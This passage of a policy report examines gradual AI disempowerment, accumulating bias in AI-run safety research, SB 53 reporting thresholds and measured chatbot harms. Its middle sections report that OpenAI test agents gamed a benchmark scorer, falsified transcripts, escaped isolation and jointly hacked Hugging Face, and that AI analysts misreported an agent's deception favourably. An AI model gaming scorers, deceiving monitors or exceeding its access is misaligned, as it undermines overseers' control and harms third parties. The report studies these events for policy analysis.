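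AI advisers may also answer to someone other than the user. One reply imagined an AI telling its user that only a massive reform of government would help. The AI then refused to advise on anything that might destabilise the government, because that would be illegal and overseers loyal to the government were monitoring it. It offered mental health advice instead. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, another forum discussion, one author called current technical plans necessary but not sufficient.

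### What employment figures can show

Researchers can already observe part of one step in the argument, the replacement of workers. Bales notes that large language models are already automating some intellectual work, but employment could still rise or fall. Automation can lower wages or put people out of work, but it can also make workers more productive, which raises demand for the tasks that machines don't do, and create new jobs, as computers did in IT support. Even then, unemployment could rise for a time while people learn new skills.

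Employment figures can be hard to interpret. If call centres cut jobs in rich countries while hiring in poorer ones, companies might be replacing workers with chatbots, moving the work to where wages are lower, or doing both.

A fall in jobs that coincided with the spread of chatbots wouldn't prove that chatbots caused it, since companies also cut staff for other reasons, such as weak demand. Jedlička points out that the public's reaction to layoffs may depend less on their true cause than on what people blame for them.

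Even a clear trend in call centres would be weak evidence of disempowerment, which requires AI to replace people in nearly every important role. Earlier machines eliminated many occupations without replacing people that widely. Employment is also only a rough measure of influence, because people who lose their jobs can still vote and some workers may spend the day approving decisions that an AI has already made.

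### When SB 53 would apply

For most of the gradual scenario, SB 53 would not require anyone to assess or report people's loss of influence. A large frontier developer would still have to publish its framework and its summaries of catastrophic risk, but these documents would not have to mention that loss.

Suppose a company replaces 10,000 employees with a frontier model. Nobody has died or been seriously injured, and lost wages probably don't count as damage to property. A federal agency might then hand its decisions to the model, but the Act excludes any risk that comes from the government's lawful activity. Lobbying and cultural change aren't on the list of model conduct that can make a risk catastrophic.

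The item on that list that comes closest to covering this scenario is a model's escape from the control of its developer or user. But here the public loses control of the institutions that use the model, while those institutions keep control of the model itself. The duty to report a loss of control has the same limit. The broader trigger in the federal FRONTIER Act also refers to control of a frontier model, so applying it to control of a society would be a stretch.

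Even deaths would not necessarily meet SB 53's threshold. In the severe scenario that Chin models, people without work can't afford basic necessities. If 5,000 of them died over several years, that would be a hundred times the law's figure of 50, but the deaths would not come from one incident, and no model would have done anything on the law's list. Chin expects that society would have to manage much of this risk downstream, through how it adopts AI and provides for people. A law about developers largely can't reach those decisions.

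The conflict that Jedlička expects could produce plenty of incidents, but most would not be the kind that single-incident thresholds cover. If 60 people died in a riot over lost jobs, the number of deaths would exceed the threshold, but people would have caused them, and no model would have committed a crime or escaped control.

In the MISTER story, the developer would probably have a duty to report, but only at the end. It would have to report the cyberattack if a frontier model carried it out without meaningful human oversight and more than 50 people died or were seriously injured as a result. A lawyer might dispute whether attacks on three continents were a single incident, but the blackout on one of them could easily cause more than 50 casualties. If criminals were closely directing the model, however, the attack might not qualify.

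Long before 2040, the duty to assess risk would require a large developer to consider whether its model could carry out such an attack, but not whether years of lost jobs and declining trust had left society unable to recover from one.

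## Can small misaligned actions add up to a catastrophe?

Small misaligned actions could add up to a catastrophe if most of them push in the same direction and people don't correct them in time. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has described how such errors could build up and when people could keep fixing them.

### Getting what we can measure

In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) argues that machine learning will make people much better at achieving goals they can measure than goals they can't. For example, a developer can train a system to reduce reported crime because every report is a data point, but nobody has a similar count of unreported crimes.

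At first the measure and the goal tend to improve together. Suppose a city uses AI to direct its police, and the system reduces both reported and actual burglaries by sending patrols to the right streets. Once the easy gains are gone, it may be easier for the system to discourage reports than to prevent more burglaries, perhaps by making the online form longer. Reported burglaries then keep falling while actual burglaries start to rise, even though no single change to the form is a disaster.

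Christiano expects that for a while people will notice such problems and fix them with better measures and extra rules. As the systems grow more complex, he expects people to find it harder to judge whether the fixes work, so they will have to rely on yet another measure to tell them. The gap between the measures and what people want will then widen, which he calls a "slow-rolling catastrophe".

One reason to doubt Christiano's argument is that governments and companies have long pursued misleading targets without ruining society. His argument requires AI to widen the gap between those targets and what people want faster than people can improve their measures, and he doesn't measure either speed. The second half of his essay describes a more sudden failure, in which training produces systems that seek influence and many of them fail together during a crisis. A single-incident threshold would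 be more likely to cover that kind of failure.

### When people can correct the errors

In *Low stakes alignment* (2021), Christiano considers a special case in which only a large number of decisions together can do serious harm. Developers can then keep training a system on its recent decisions. Its mistakes in an unfamiliar situation do little harm before the next round of training corrects them, so the system doesn't have to be right the first time.

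Christiano uses this special case to isolate one part of the alignment problem, finding a good objective to train on. He doesn't assume that the real world is like this. Finding a good objective remains difficult even when the stakes are low. If training rewards lower crime figures, more training will only make the police system better at lowering the figures. Correction works only if someone can recognise and penalise the errors.

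The damage must also still be reversible when they do. On AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety, Christiano discussed a world in which people have made a collective system much more powerful than themselves. People would have no alternative to it, the system could stop them from interfering, and eventually they could no longer "roll back those changes". Each decision along the way might be easy to reverse, so someone who checked them one at a time could miss the point at which their combined effect became permanent.

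### Bias and noise

Errors build up much faster when they share a direction. Suppose an AI system makes 10,000 spending decisions for a city, and each is wrong by about $100. If the errors are independent and equally likely to be too high or too low, most of them cancel out. The typical total error grows with the square root of the number of decisions, so it is about √10,000 × $100, or $10,000.

Suppose every decision is also 0.1 units too high. This bias doesn't cancel out, so over 10,000 decisions it adds up to 1,000 units.

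| Decisions | Typical total of random errors of 1 unit | Total of a constant bias of 0.1 unit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 100,000 |

The bias is a tenth the size of the random error in any one decision, so an investigator who examined only that decision would almost certainly miss it. Over 400 decisions, however, the uncertainty in the average error (its standard error) falls to 1/√400, or 0.05 units, and a bias of 0.1 would start to stand out. If the city found and removed the bias at that point, it would have lost 40 units instead of 1,000.

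This is how correction should work when the stakes are low, but it requires an auditor who knows what each decision should have been. An auditor with the same bias as the system would find an average error of zero.

Errors can also build up without a constant bias if they are correlated. A correlation of 0.01 between the 10,000 random errors would raise their typical total from 100 units to about 1,005, by the variance formula used earlier for firms that fail together. The total could be too high or too low, but it would be as large as the one the bias produced. Using one model for all the decisions might be enough to cause such a correlation.

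The arithmetic applies only to errors that affect the same total. If a chatbot tells one patient to take too much of a drug and another to take too little, the errors don't cancel, because both patients may be hurt. Bias matters most when many small results feed into one important figure, such as a laboratory's estimate of how safe its next model is.

### Errors in AI-run safety research

Alignment researcher John Wentworth has argued that AI could lead a laboratory into disaster without plotting against anyone. In his scenario, the laboratory asks AI systems to work out how to make a much more capable model safe. The systems produce research that looks right but is subtly wrong, nobody notices, and the laboratory builds the model.

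Suppose a laboratory estimates how often its new model misbehaves by averaging 25 AI-run studies. The true rate is 20%. Each study has a random error of about 5 percentage points and also understates the rate by 3 points. Averaging reduces the random error to about 1 point but leaves the 3-point bias unchanged. The laboratory would typically report a rate of 17%, plus or minus 2 points, which excludes the true rate. Running more studies would narrow this range without correcting the bias.

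There would be no incident to report, because each study would be only slightly wrong and no system would have broken down. Harm would come later, if the laboratory released a model it would have held back had it known the true rate.

Such errors may tend to make results look better than they are, for two reasons. Developers train models partly on human approval, which helped make GPT-4o too agreeable. People also tend to check unwelcome results more carefully than welcome ones, so errors that make a model look safe are more likely to go unnoticed. Neither reason establishes how large the bias is, or whether today's AI researchers have one.

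The investigation of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, is a small real example. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined how agents from OpenAI carried out the break-in. Two of the investigators work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and the third works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They had more than a thousand very long transcripts to read and gave much of the work to AI agents they described as "often-unreliable".

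In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project and gave it an innocent-looking description. The AI analyst didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A footnote in the report, quoted in the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation*, calls the AI's analysis "substantially misleading". A second AI analyst, asked by the investigators to review the case, suggested that the first might have been too harsh. The investigators saw no sign that either analyst was lying.

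Both analysts erred in the agent's favour. A shared bias would produce this pattern, but one case can't establish that they have one. People caught the mistake, though it is harder to know how many similar mistakes they would catch if AI systems wrote thousands of such analyses a week.

Laboratories can estimate the bias by giving AI researchers problems with known answers, or by planting errors for them to find. These tests are less useful for judging whether a safety method will work on a model more capable than today's, because nobody knows the answer yet.

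People may also see only a summary of the evidence. A participant in the LessWrong discussion noted that Anthropic's August 2026 risk report describes AI systems summarising agents' work in several layers, and worried that the summaries could present misbehaviour too favourably. Even a slight bias in each layer could add up before a person reads the result.

SB 53 requires large developers to submit summaries of internal-use risk even when no incident has occurred. The summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule, according to *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, a web page of the state's Office of Emergency Services. But if AI-run research has made a risk assessment too optimistic, the summary will repeat the error.

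### The July 2026 break-in

On 8 July 2026 OpenAI began a round of tests that launched tens of thousands of agents. The tests used ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well AI systems can hack. OpenAI had tried to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

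Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents that set out to cheat had accidentally been given impossible tasks. Within hours, these agents could produce the right answers without doing the hacking. They kept looking for ways to fool the automatic scorer because they wrongly expected it to check how they had found the answers. Most joined the attack on Hugging Face to learn how the scorer worked.

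The agents shared a goal, so their actions added up. They divided up the work, and some risked failing their own tests to get information for the others. If each had found a different way to cheat on its own task, OpenAI might have had 1,200 small failures instead. At least one agent refused to take part because it recognised the attack as malicious.

The case is still an imperfect example of accumulating harm, because breaking into another company's servers is serious in itself and the attack took only days. The damage was also limited. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the agents accessed five customer datasets and that, according to Hugging Face, no other customer-facing models or data were affected.

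### Whether SB 53 covered the break-in

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the news site Mission Local.

Nobody is known to have been hurt, and the damage was far less than a billion dollars. Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that this leaves only the deception trigger, which has three conditions.

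**The model must deceive its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.** When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, it wasn't clear whether the agents had tried to hide what they did. Wijk and colleagues later examined transcripts and found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of them, though only on a small scale. Greenblatt's summary (2026) adds that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people and were mainly trying to fool the scorer. The state could reply that the scorer and the transcripts are both part of how OpenAI monitors its models.

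**The deception must occur outside a test designed to elicit it.** This criterion was arguably met, since the test was designed to elicit hacking rather than deception.

**The deception must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk.** Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest condition to meet, because so little harm resulted. But the agents carried out a cyberattack without human supervision and escaped their developer's control. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk lists both, and the incident fell short of it only in scale. The state could argue that 700 agents cooperating on an attack nobody ordered make a larger attack more likely.

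Snow spoke 16 days before Wijk and colleagues published their findings, so a lawyer could now make a stronger case for reporting than in early August. Arnold and Llerena also object to the rule's design, because a developer may have to investigate an incident before it can tell whether the incident demonstrates greater risk, yet a report is supposed to prompt that investigation.

The July 2025 draft of SB 53 might have settled the matter because its deception trigger was broader. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the break-in. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 but asked California to strengthen SB 53 after the attack, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*.

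Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that under the EU AI Act, by contrast, the break-in was reportable, though similar incidents in future might not be. OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the break-in.

### California's lawsuit

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance provision of its Civil Code, but not SB 53. However, California prosecutors can use the Unfair Competition Law's ban on "unlawful" practices to enforce other statutes.

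Both of the cited laws let the state rely on a pattern of conduct, and neither requires 50 casualties or a single incident. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards. A public nuisance interferes with rights shared by a community or a large number of people, so a nuisance claim suits harm that is spread thinly. According to the complaint, the break-in was not "an isolated incident", and OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

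Under SB 53, the state would want to treat many injuries as one incident, but under the Unfair Competition Law it has an incentive to count more violations, because the law allows a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If each of 80 losses of control counted as one violation by each of the two OpenAI entities named in the suit, the total would be only $400,000. A court might count differently, for example by the number of misleading statements. Bonta is also asking for orders that would make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them, which could matter far more than the penalties.

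These are still allegations. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The company also says it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack.

### Whether serious misalignment shows itself

The break-in supports the view that serious misalignment produces visible incidents. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack, and the public learned of it within days. Investigations, a lawsuit and calls for stricter laws followed. One of the investigators calls it "a major warning shot" in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, but adds that it might be the last.

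The events before the attack are less reassuring. iTnews' *Paranoid OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to hide benchmark cheating* reports that a team at OpenAI had seen similar behaviour during training in May, seven weeks earlier. According to KQED, Hugging Face shut down the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests.

According to Xinhua, the complaint says OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 losses of control. Another attack in May, on a German website, became public only in September, when Reuters reported it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* notes that METR has documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log them systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth.

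Better logs would help people find patterns among small incidents, but only among incidents that someone had noticed. The 80 losses of control were distinct events that OpenAI could count, so the break-in is much stronger evidence that companies underreport incidents than that misalignment can build up without any incidents. But the break-in can't rule out such a buildup, because a slight bias in safety research would involve no intrusion for people outside the laboratory to detect.

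## What diffuse harm has been measured, and would incident reports catch it?

Researchers have counted some of the ways chatbots may hurt people, though a slight bias in safety research may leave nothing for outsiders to count. The best-known figures cover signs of mental illness among ChatGPT users, distorted beliefs in conversations with Claude, and sexualised images made by xAI's chatbot, Grok. None of these figures came from incident reports. OpenAI and Anthropic searched their own users' conversations, and outside researchers counted images Grok had posted publicly.

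### Signs of crisis among ChatGPT users

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives three estimates for the users active in a given week:

- About 0.07% show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania.
- About 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent.
- About 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

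ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so The Decoder put the first group at about 560,000 people and the other two at 1.2 million each. The groups overlap, so adding them would count some people twice.

OpenAI warns that these initial estimates could change materially. When a condition is rare, even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. If OpenAI's software wrongly flagged only one user in 2,000, that would be 400,000 people. OpenAI doesn't give the actual error rate.

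The figures also don't establish that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress. Some people in any large population are in crisis, and OpenAI did not compare its users with similar people who don't use chatbots. The 0.07% figure is compatible with ChatGPT having increased the number of people with signs of psychosis or mania by 5%, in which case about 27,000 of the 560,000 would have been well without it. It is also compatible with a 5% reduction, in which case ChatGPT spared about 29,000 others.

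OpenAI has better evidence about how its models respond to people in distress. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 met the company's standards in 27% of more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about mental health, and an updated version met them in 92%. OpenAI chose hard cases, so the earlier model's 73% failure rate does not apply to real users in general. Still, the gap suggests that one update can change how a chatbot responds to a very large number of vulnerable people.

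### Distorted beliefs in conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?*, the study of Claude mentioned earlier, covers 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. The researchers, two of whom work at Anthropic, looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning the potential for a conversation to lead users to believe false things, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values. Suppose someone asks Claude about a plan to clear a local forest. Claude might convince them that the forest is only scrubland, pressure them into caring less about it, or draft a public comment that misstates their view.

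One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a more capable one rated the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". A conversation's potential for false beliefs counted as severe if, for example, Claude confirmed a user's delusion about a government plot. *Who's in Charge?* reports that more than 95% of the ratings fell within one level of a human's rating. That is a generous standard, because a model could rate every moderate conversation as severe and still be within one level. The filter also discarded about a tenth of the conversations that the researchers wanted to keep.

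About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to give the user false beliefs. The other two kinds were rarer. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such conversations. The researchers also looked for signs that harm had already happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message that Claude had written. They found signs of actual false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of regretted or uncharacteristic actions in 0.018%. The true rates are probably higher, because many people who regret taking advice never tell the chatbot.

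Complaints would be a poor way to find these cases. Most of the users who had adopted false beliefs went on believing them, and people who think a chatbot has shown them the truth have no reason to report it to the state. In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief. But users gave lower ratings when they regretted what they had done, so complaints could reveal some of the harm.

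In the same sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential for harm rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June. Anthropic had recently released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but the rise continued over several months, so the release alone can't explain it. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. Or better models may have made fewer ordinary mistakes for people to complain about, which would leave personal conversations as a larger share of those rated. Signs of actual harm also rose that summer but fell again by the end of the period.

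As with ChatGPT, some users had problems before they turned to Claude. About one conversation in 300 had signs of severe vulnerability, and many of these people described bereavement, abuse, illness or money troubles. *Who's in Charge?* concludes that people turn to AI during crises, and disempowerment was more common in their conversations. Claude may have made some of them worse and helped others. The evidence of benefit is also limited. The study of AI companions that Li and colleagues cite found momentary reductions in loneliness over a week, but it doesn't show what happens over a year.

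### Sexualised images from Grok

The cause is much less doubtful with Grok, because the chatbot made the images. In late December 2025, X users began asking Grok to undress people in photographs. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026), the researcher Genevieve Oh counted about 6,700 "sexually suggestive or nudifying" images an hour over 24 hours. TechSpot reported that the other leading websites for such images averaged 79 an hour combined.

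The figure of 6,700 is Oh's average for 5 to 6 January, and her category included images that were merely suggestive. Gomez and colleagues wrongly attribute it to the research group AI Forensics and describe it as a peak rate of non-consensual images. AI Forensics' own study, *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), examined 20,000 images that Grok made between 25 December and 1 January. A Google model classified 53% as containing people in minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis, and a manual check of 100 images supported this classification. About 2% depicted people who appeared to be 18 or younger.

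The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days. LexisNexis puts this at 190 a minute, which is about 11,400 an hour and well above the supposed peak. According to The Decoder, the centre classified 12,995 of 20,000 sampled images as sexualised and scaled that share up to the 4.6 million images Grok had made. It did not say how many people had consented. Its estimate of 23,338 images of children is based on 101 images in the sample, so sampling error alone could put the true number between about 19,000 and 28,000.

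SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk would not cover these images, because users requested them and the Act's list of model conduct does not include making them. Yet the public learned about them within days, because Grok had posted them on a social network where anyone could count them. Authorities in several countries opened investigations, and X began restricting the feature on 8 January. By mid-January, fewer than 10% of Grok's images on X showed people in minimal attire, according to AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026), although Grok's own website and app could still produce far more explicit images.

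Outsiders can detect diffuse harm without a reporting rule if each injury leaves a public trace. Conversations with ChatGPT and Claude are private, so outsiders can't count any resulting injuries in the same way.

### Vioxx and the limits of case reports

Even if every injured user filed a report, regulators might not be able to tell the cause from the reports. Drug regulators faced this problem with the painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx. More than 80 million people took it between 1999 and 2004. Its manufacturer withdrew it in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Many users were elderly, and some would have had heart attacks anyway.

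Suppose 100,000 patients take such a drug for a year, and it raises the number who have a heart attack by 18%, from 1,000 to 1,180. Nobody can tell which 180 patients the drug harmed. The chance that it caused any one patient's heart attack is only about 15%, so a doctor who blames age or smoking will usually be right. Across the whole group, an excess of 180 is easy to detect if someone knows to expect 1,000, because chance alone would rarely move the total by more than about 65. A few reports would be enough to reveal a more distinctive harm, such as patients' skin turning blue.

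*Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026) compared 3,218 British rofecoxib users who had a first heart attack, stroke or heart failure with 10,745 similar users who had not. People currently taking the drug had an 18% higher risk than people who had stopped. The researchers also compared each patient's use just before the event with the same patient's use in earlier months, which rules out fixed differences between people as an explanation. The increase in risk was 83% by this method, which could have detected the danger within two years of the drug's arrival in Britain.

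The two methods give different estimates of the risk, and researchers in 2026 knew which injury to look for. But Moslemzadeh and colleagues give two reasons why voluntary reports did so badly. Doctors and patients fail to report more than 90% of serious drug reactions, by one estimate, and the reports they do send are poor at revealing that a drug causes an injury that is common anyway.

*Review of the cardiovascular safety of COXIBs compared to NSAIDS* describes an American analysis of 8,143 cases of serious coronary heart disease, 2,210 of them fatal. The odds of such disease were 59% higher with rofecoxib than with celecoxib, a similar painkiller, and about three and a half times as high with large doses of rofecoxib.

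A comparison group helps only if people interpret it correctly. *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* reports that in June 2000, U.S. regulators received the results of a trial in which 0.5% of patients on rofecoxib had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of those on naproxen, another painkiller. The first explanation was that naproxen protected the heart. Rofecoxib's label carried no warning about heart attacks and strokes until 2002, and the drug stayed on sale until a trial against a placebo found the same danger.

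Moslemzadeh and colleagues mention a potential 1.3 million extra heart attacks, strokes and similar events worldwide, assuming that all 80 million users faced the same added risk as patients in the placebo trial. That figure is probably too high, because the risk in their data was clearly higher only after more than three months of continuous use, and many people take painkillers for less time than that. Even a twentieth of that total would be 65,000 events, and a doctor could not have confidently blamed the drug for any one of them.

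Psychosis and suicide also occur without chatbots, so similar studies might help determine whether chatbots increase them. Comparing people with their own past would be less reliable here, because a developing crisis can lead someone to use a chatbot more. If a model update reached some users before others, comparing those two groups would be more reliable. Either approach would probably require linking conversations to medical records, which raises privacy problems.

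### Trajectory neglect

Li and colleagues argued in October 2026 that AI safety work suffers from "trajectory neglect". They say it concentrates on vivid catastrophes, single outputs and identifiable incidents, and so underestimates harms that depend on a history of use, which are hard to see.

Incident reports can miss gradual harm because no single reply stands out. Suppose someone keeps asking a chatbot whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply might be sympathetic, plausible and within the rules, so none would alarm a reviewer, while the person gradually finds other explanations harder to consider. The Claude study found a similar pattern in real conversations. Where the potential for false beliefs was moderate or severe, it usually grew as the conversation went on.

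Attribution is another reason. As with Vioxx, a problem that appears after someone uses the product may have a different cause.

Diffuse harm is also hard to measure. Researchers have to choose which outcome to measure, for how long and against what baseline, and an average can hide a group that suffers. Li and colleagues cite research on adolescents in which social media use was associated with better moods for some, worse moods for others and little change for the rest. In the Claude data, about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe disempowerment potential, compared with less than 1% of those about software. But splitting the data into ever smaller groups can produce false alarms.

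Li and colleagues argue by analogy with social media and don't measure any harm from AI. The OpenAI and Anthropic studies are also evidence that developers pay some attention to gradual harm. OpenAI has added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests, and it checks how its models behave in long conversations. But Anthropic's Claude study examined each conversation in isolation, so it could not detect changes over months of use.

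### A stress test of reporting criteria

Gomez and colleagues tried to find out which AI incidents a reporting system would catch. They drew up their own criteria, based on AI laws and on rules from fields such as public health and finance, and applied them in order to ten cases:

1. Did AI help cause the incident?
2. Does existing law exclude this kind of incident, as it often does for military uses?
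3. Did a model help with a weapon of mass destruction or escape its developer's control, or did someone steal its weights? If so, escalate at once, even without confirmed harm.
4. Does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones? If so, assess them together.
5. What kind of harm occurred, and how severe was it?
6. Does containing it require international coordination?
7. Could permanent damage in one country affect others?
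8. Was it a near miss that exposed a weakness elsewhere?

"Escalate" meant an incident needed international coordination, "alert" meant countries should share information or offer support, and "discard" meant no international response was necessary.

| Case | Outcome |
|---|---|
| State-sponsored hackers using Claude Code | Escalate |
| Grok's sexualised images | Escalate |
| Psychological harm from chatbots | Escalate |
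| Russian influence campaigns using generative AI | Escalate |
| Websites seeding AI training data with Russian disinformation | Escalate |
| Exposed database of Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert |
| AI agent that publicly targeted a programmer who had rejected its code | Alert |
| Alleged ricin plot with no confirmed AI involvement | Discard |
| Israeli military's reported use of AI to choose targets | Discard |
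| OpenAI's alleged failure to warn authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |

The Grok images and the psychological harm led to escalation only because the fourth criterion let the assessors consider many small injuries together, which is a good argument for an aggregation rule. However, the fifth criterion requires a severity of at least 4 out of 5, and neither case reached 4 in any category of harm when the assessors applied the scale's numerical descriptions. Both scored 3 in several categories, but the framework has no way to combine those scores. The decision to escalate therefore seems to have depended partly on the assessors' sense that the harm was severe.

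Ten cases are too few to estimate how often reporting rules fail. Gomez and colleagues chose the cases to cover particular kinds of risk, and they acknowledge that other assessors might have reached different verdicts. They had no independent list of incidents that deserved escalation to check their results against. They were also testing their own framework, so their criticisms of SB 53 and the EU AI Act depend on how well they read those laws.

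### Four ways that rules miss incidents

Gomez and colleagues identify four design patterns that cause reporting rules to miss incidents. The first is waiting for confirmed harm when the danger calls for earlier action. Countries must report even a single case of smallpox to the World Health Organization. But an AI developer might see its model help someone with a biological weapon and never learn what happened next, so a rule that requires confirmed harm would miss the incident.

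Most of SB 53's triggers fit this pattern. In the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the definition that governs incident reports covers only thefts of model weights that result in "death or bodily injury". Gomez and colleagues write that a theft is also reportable if it causes property damage, but that wording comes from the chapter on whistleblowers. If thieves used a stolen model to empty bank accounts, the theft would not be reportable under this trigger. The reporting rule is narrower than Gomez and colleagues thought, which strengthens their criticism.

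The second pattern is assessing each incident individually. SB 53 does this because it has no rule for aggregating incidents. The EU AI Act refers to risks that can spread "at scale across the value chain", but Gomez and colleagues find that the Act provides no working method for detecting a pattern across incidents.

A third pattern is thresholds that developers can't apply in practice. The EU AI Act, for example, counts "serious harm to a person's health" without defining "serious" in measurable terms. Gomez and colleagues contrast this with SB 53's precise figures of 50 people and a billion dollars, which are clear but exclude moderate harm. The 50-person threshold is still open to interpretation, because SB 53 doesn't define "serious injury". It also omits the word "bodily" there, although it uses it for stolen weights and loss of control, so a lawyer could argue that psychiatric injuries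 count towards the 50.

Incident reports are still valuable for harms that result from a clear event. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, used a public database of AI incidents to identify six ways AI causes harm, and it calls reporting a critical policy tool. It also found that harm so far correlates only weakly with a model's capabilities, and that many incidents involved systems built for a single purpose. SB 53 would not require reports about those systems even if it had an aggregation rule, because its reporting duty covers only frontier models.

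### Standing conditions

The fourth pattern is applying rules designed for events to standing conditions, which are ongoing harms across a population that have no clear start, end or single event. Gomez and colleagues give psychological harm from chatbots and the gradual decline of reliable information as examples. If regulators treated the presence of such harm as an incident, they would get the same alert every week, but if they didn't, they might never hear about it.

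Gomez and colleagues propose that regulators watch for unusual changes in the rate or severity of harm, as financial firms do with fraud losses. This would require companies to measure the same things repeatedly. OpenAI's "signs of psychosis or mania" and Anthropic's "disempowerment potential" overlap, but nobody can add them or use them to rank the companies. Readers can also confuse the categories. Gomez and colleagues, for example, describe OpenAI's 0.07% as including suicidal ideation, which OpenAI counted separately.

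Developers hold most of the data and, as Gomez and colleagues point out, have the least incentive to report what they find. OpenAI and Anthropic published their figures voluntarily. SB 53 would not have required publication and does not require either company to repeat the measurements.

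## How did financial regulators come to look beyond single banks?

Bank regulators have far more data than AI regulators, but before 2008 they used it mostly to judge one bank at a time. Rules that made each bank look safe could force all the banks to sell assets at once, endangering them all. The older, microprudential rules aim to keep each institution from failing. Since the financial crisis of 2007–09, governments have added macroprudential rules, which aim to reduce "systemic risk", the risk that the whole financial system fails.

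### How a safety rule can spread losses

Suppose a bank has assets worth 100, which it bought with 95 of borrowed money and 5 of its own. The 5 is its equity, and its leverage, the ratio of assets to equity, is 20 to 1, the highest the rules allow. If prices fall by 1%, the assets are worth 99. The bank still owes 95, so its equity is 4, which can support assets of only 80. The loss of 1 therefore forces the bank to sell 19 of its assets and use the money to repay debt.

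One bank could probably sell 19 without moving the market. But if every bank holds similar assets and follows the same rule, they all sell together and prices fall again. Suppose each round of sales lowers prices by another 1%:

| Fall in prices | Equity after the fall | Assets the bank must sell | Assets left |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 1% | 4.0 | 19.0 | 80.0 |
| Second 1% | 3.2 | 15.2 | 64.0 |
| Third 1% | 2.6 | 12.2 | 51.2 |

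Prices have fallen by just under 3% in total, but the bank has shrunk by almost half. It has obeyed the rule throughout, and an inspector who checked its books after any of these sales would find leverage of exactly 20 to 1.

The damage depends on how far the sales move prices. If the first round lowered prices by only 0.1%, the bank's next sale would be about 1.5 and the selling would soon fade. Spare equity also helps, because if the bank had started with equity of 7, it could have absorbed a 2.1% fall in prices before it had to sell anything.

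### Where the idea came from

Economists described this problem well before the crisis. Crockett, who ran the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, gave a speech to bank supervisors titled *Marrying the micro- and macro-prudential dimensions of financial stability* (2000). The speech disputed the view that the financial system is stable as long as every institution in it is sound.

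Crockett thought this view set too strict a goal, because an economy can survive the occasional bank failure, and protecting every bank weakens the incentive to be careful. It also gave too little protection against crises, because it ignored how banks' behaviour affects other banks. A single bank is wise to lend less in a recession, but if all banks lend less, the recession deepens and more of their borrowers default. Crockett argued that costly crises come less often from one failure that spreads than from many institutions' exposure to the same risk, a pattern that resembles algorithmic monoculture.

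Crockett also warned that the usual indicators of risk are lowest near the peak of a boom, when the danger is greatest. Asset prices are high, few borrowers are defaulting, and banks set little aside for losses. Banks should therefore build their defences in good years, even though nobody can predict when the bad ones will come.

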